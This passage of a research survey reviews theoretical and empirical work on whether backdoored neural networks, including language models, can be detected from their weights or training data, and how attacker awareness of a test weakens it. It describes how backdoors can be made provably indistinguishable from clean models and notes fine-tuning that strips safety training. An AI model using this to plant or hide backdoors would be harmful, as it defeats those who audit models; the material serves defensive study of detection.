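Some backdoors would defeat secret tests as well as public ones. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can backdoor some simple networks so that no efficient algorithm can tell them from honestly trained ones, even with access to every weight. The proof assumes that certain problems used in cryptography are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Confirming that the trainer followed the agreed procedure would not help, because the trainer can tamper with the random numbers the procedure uses.

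Three later papers cover other networks: *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024), *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026), and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026).

| Work | Networks covered | Assumption behind the hiding | Who cannot detect the backdoor |
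|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Two types with one hidden layer and random weights | Some cryptographic problems are hard | Anyone with realistic computing power |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks whose developers scramble them before release, honest developers included | A very strong form of scrambling exists | Anyone with realistic computing power |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers, with noise added to some weights | A faint pattern in a few coordinates of noisy data is hard to find | Anyone with realistic computing power |
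| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and some limits on the other layers | None | Anyone, even with unlimited computing power |

The last result has a simple consequence for reference ranges. Bogdanov and colleagues bound the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which is the largest possible difference in the probability of any outcome. If that distance is ε, then for every statistic,

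share of backdoored models outside the range ≤ share of clean models outside it + ε.

If ε is 0.01, a range that flags 5% of clean models flags at most 6% of backdoored ones. The other three results imply a similar limit for any statistic that a computer can calculate in a reasonable time, and collecting more clean models would not help.

These theorems are limited in scope. Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor lets its owner change an input a great deal while barely changing the output, which is different from a phrase that triggers bad behaviour. They also point out that in one of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions, people without the secret can produce stronger attacks than the person who has it. Of the four, only Kalavasis and colleagues cover language models, and the scrambling they rely on is far too slow for practical use.

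Choudhary and colleagues come closest to ordinary practice. Their attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on a standard set of small photographs and lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing at detecting it.

Their proof also depends on an unusual reference population, in which "clean" networks include copies of the original network with random noise added to the weights. They use this definition because nobody has a formula for how the weights of clean pretrained networks vary. Their backdoored model is hard to distinguish from the noisy copies, but it might still stand out among networks without added noise. A range based on ordinary networks could then flag the backdoored model, but would be just as likely to flag a harmless noisy copy.

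*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) presents a backdoor for modern networks that existing weight-based defences did not catch. Here too, there is no full proof that the backdoor is undetectable. Such a proof would probably require a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed. A reference range is a rough, empirical version of that missing description.

### When knowing what is normal is not enough

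Pichler and colleagues also prove a more general result, for attackers who can only replace some of the training data. A coin toss decides whether a model is trained on clean or partly replaced data, and a detector has to say which, a task where guessing is wrong half the time.

They give the detector generous help. It sees the training data itself and knows exactly how clean data are distributed, which amounts to having a perfect norm. It doesn't know what the replaced data look like. To keep its error rate to α against every possible attack, it needs at least roughly

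√(β × number of possible examples × ln(1/2α))

training examples, where β sets how much the clean and replaced data may overlap. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.001, this comes to about 60 for a small table of flower measurements. For colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, it is more than 10^3,697. If the number of possible examples is infinite, no amount of training data is enough.

The reason resembles the birthday problem. Suppose all possible pictures are equally common in clean data, and the replacements come from a secret subset containing one in a thousand of them. No single replacement stands out, so the detector can detect a difference only when pictures repeat, which almost never happens with so many possible pictures.

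This is a worst-case result. For every detector, some combination of clean data and attack defeats it, but no single attack has to defeat every detector. Some of the undetectable cases may also be harmless, because the definition doesn't require the replaced data to do any damage. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific scenarios, but conclude that a detector has to assume something about the data or the attack.

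Using a reference range requires such an assumption even though nobody uses backdoored models to compute it, because whoever chooses the statistic is guessing that tampering will change it. Pichler and colleagues also find that clean examples are enough if a detector can learn from them to recognise any data that does not belong, for every kind of data and attack under consideration. It can then do almost as well as a detector built with exact knowledge of the attack. This result applies to detectors with access to the training data, which someone who downloads a model usually doesn't have.

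### What learning theory adds

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues ask whether a defender can recognise a backdoor trigger when it arrives. They chose this problem partly because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that it can be impossible to tell whether a model has a backdoor. An attacker changes a function so that its answer differs on a randomly chosen trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

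With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of success is about

1 − VC × ε,

ignoring a constant factor, and never below one half. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of this type can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible they are. If VC is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the product is 0.001 and the defender almost always succeeds. If it affects one in a thousand, the defender may do no better than guessing. Rare backdoors are easier to catch here because the defender can use the function's answers elsewhere to predict what the original would have said about the suspicious input.

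A defender with realistic computing power can still succeed if the functions are easy to learn from examples. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for general computer programs of reasonable size, if strong scrambling is possible, as Kalavasis and colleagues also assume. The positive results therefore support monitors such as RangeAD but not tests of a whole model.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about backdoors installed through the labels of poisoned training examples. The training procedure has to learn the attacker's trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore can't use poisoned labels to install a rule that is too hard for anyone else to learn.

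Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two kinds of secret rule about lists of numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attackers' models applied it to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on all the positions in a complicated way, both sides' models stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The attackers' models had partly memorised their training examples without learning the rule.

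Khilar cites Kaneko's argument to explain why a trigger can be read from a fine-tune's weights. The argument separates ordinary poisoning from the cryptographic constructions, in which the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers. But Kaneko shows only that a defender with labelled examples of triggers can reconstruct a trigger rule, and states that detecting a backdoor is a different problem. Someone checking an unfamiliar model has no such examples. Pichler and colleagues' impossibility result also applies, since it concerns poisoned data. Kaneko's argument therefore removes one obstacle to a norm-based test but does not show that any particular statistic will fall outside its range.

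### Who would still be caught

Much tampering involves no attempt to evade a test. People who remove a model's safety training often say so openly, though a copy may reach users under the wrong label. Harmful behaviour can also arise by accident, as when GPT-4o became malicious after fine-tuning on bad advice. Nobody is trying to evade detection when a developer compares a new training run with earlier ones, and weight statistics did distinguish the two Pythia runs that went wrong. Other attackers are careless or have never heard of the test, and Khilar's method did well against backdoors that were not designed to evade it.

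How informative a test result is therefore depends on who might have tampered with the model. Suppose the test in the earlier example, which catches 88% of backdoored models and flags 1% of clean ones, misses every model backdoored by an attacker who knows about the test.

| Share of attackers who know the test | A flag multiplies the odds of a backdoor by | A pass multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|
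| None | 88 | 0.12 |
| Half | 44 | 0.57 |
| Nine in ten | 9 | 0.92 |

If nine in ten attackers know the test, passing it is almost no evidence that a model is untampered, though a flag is still a good reason to look more closely.
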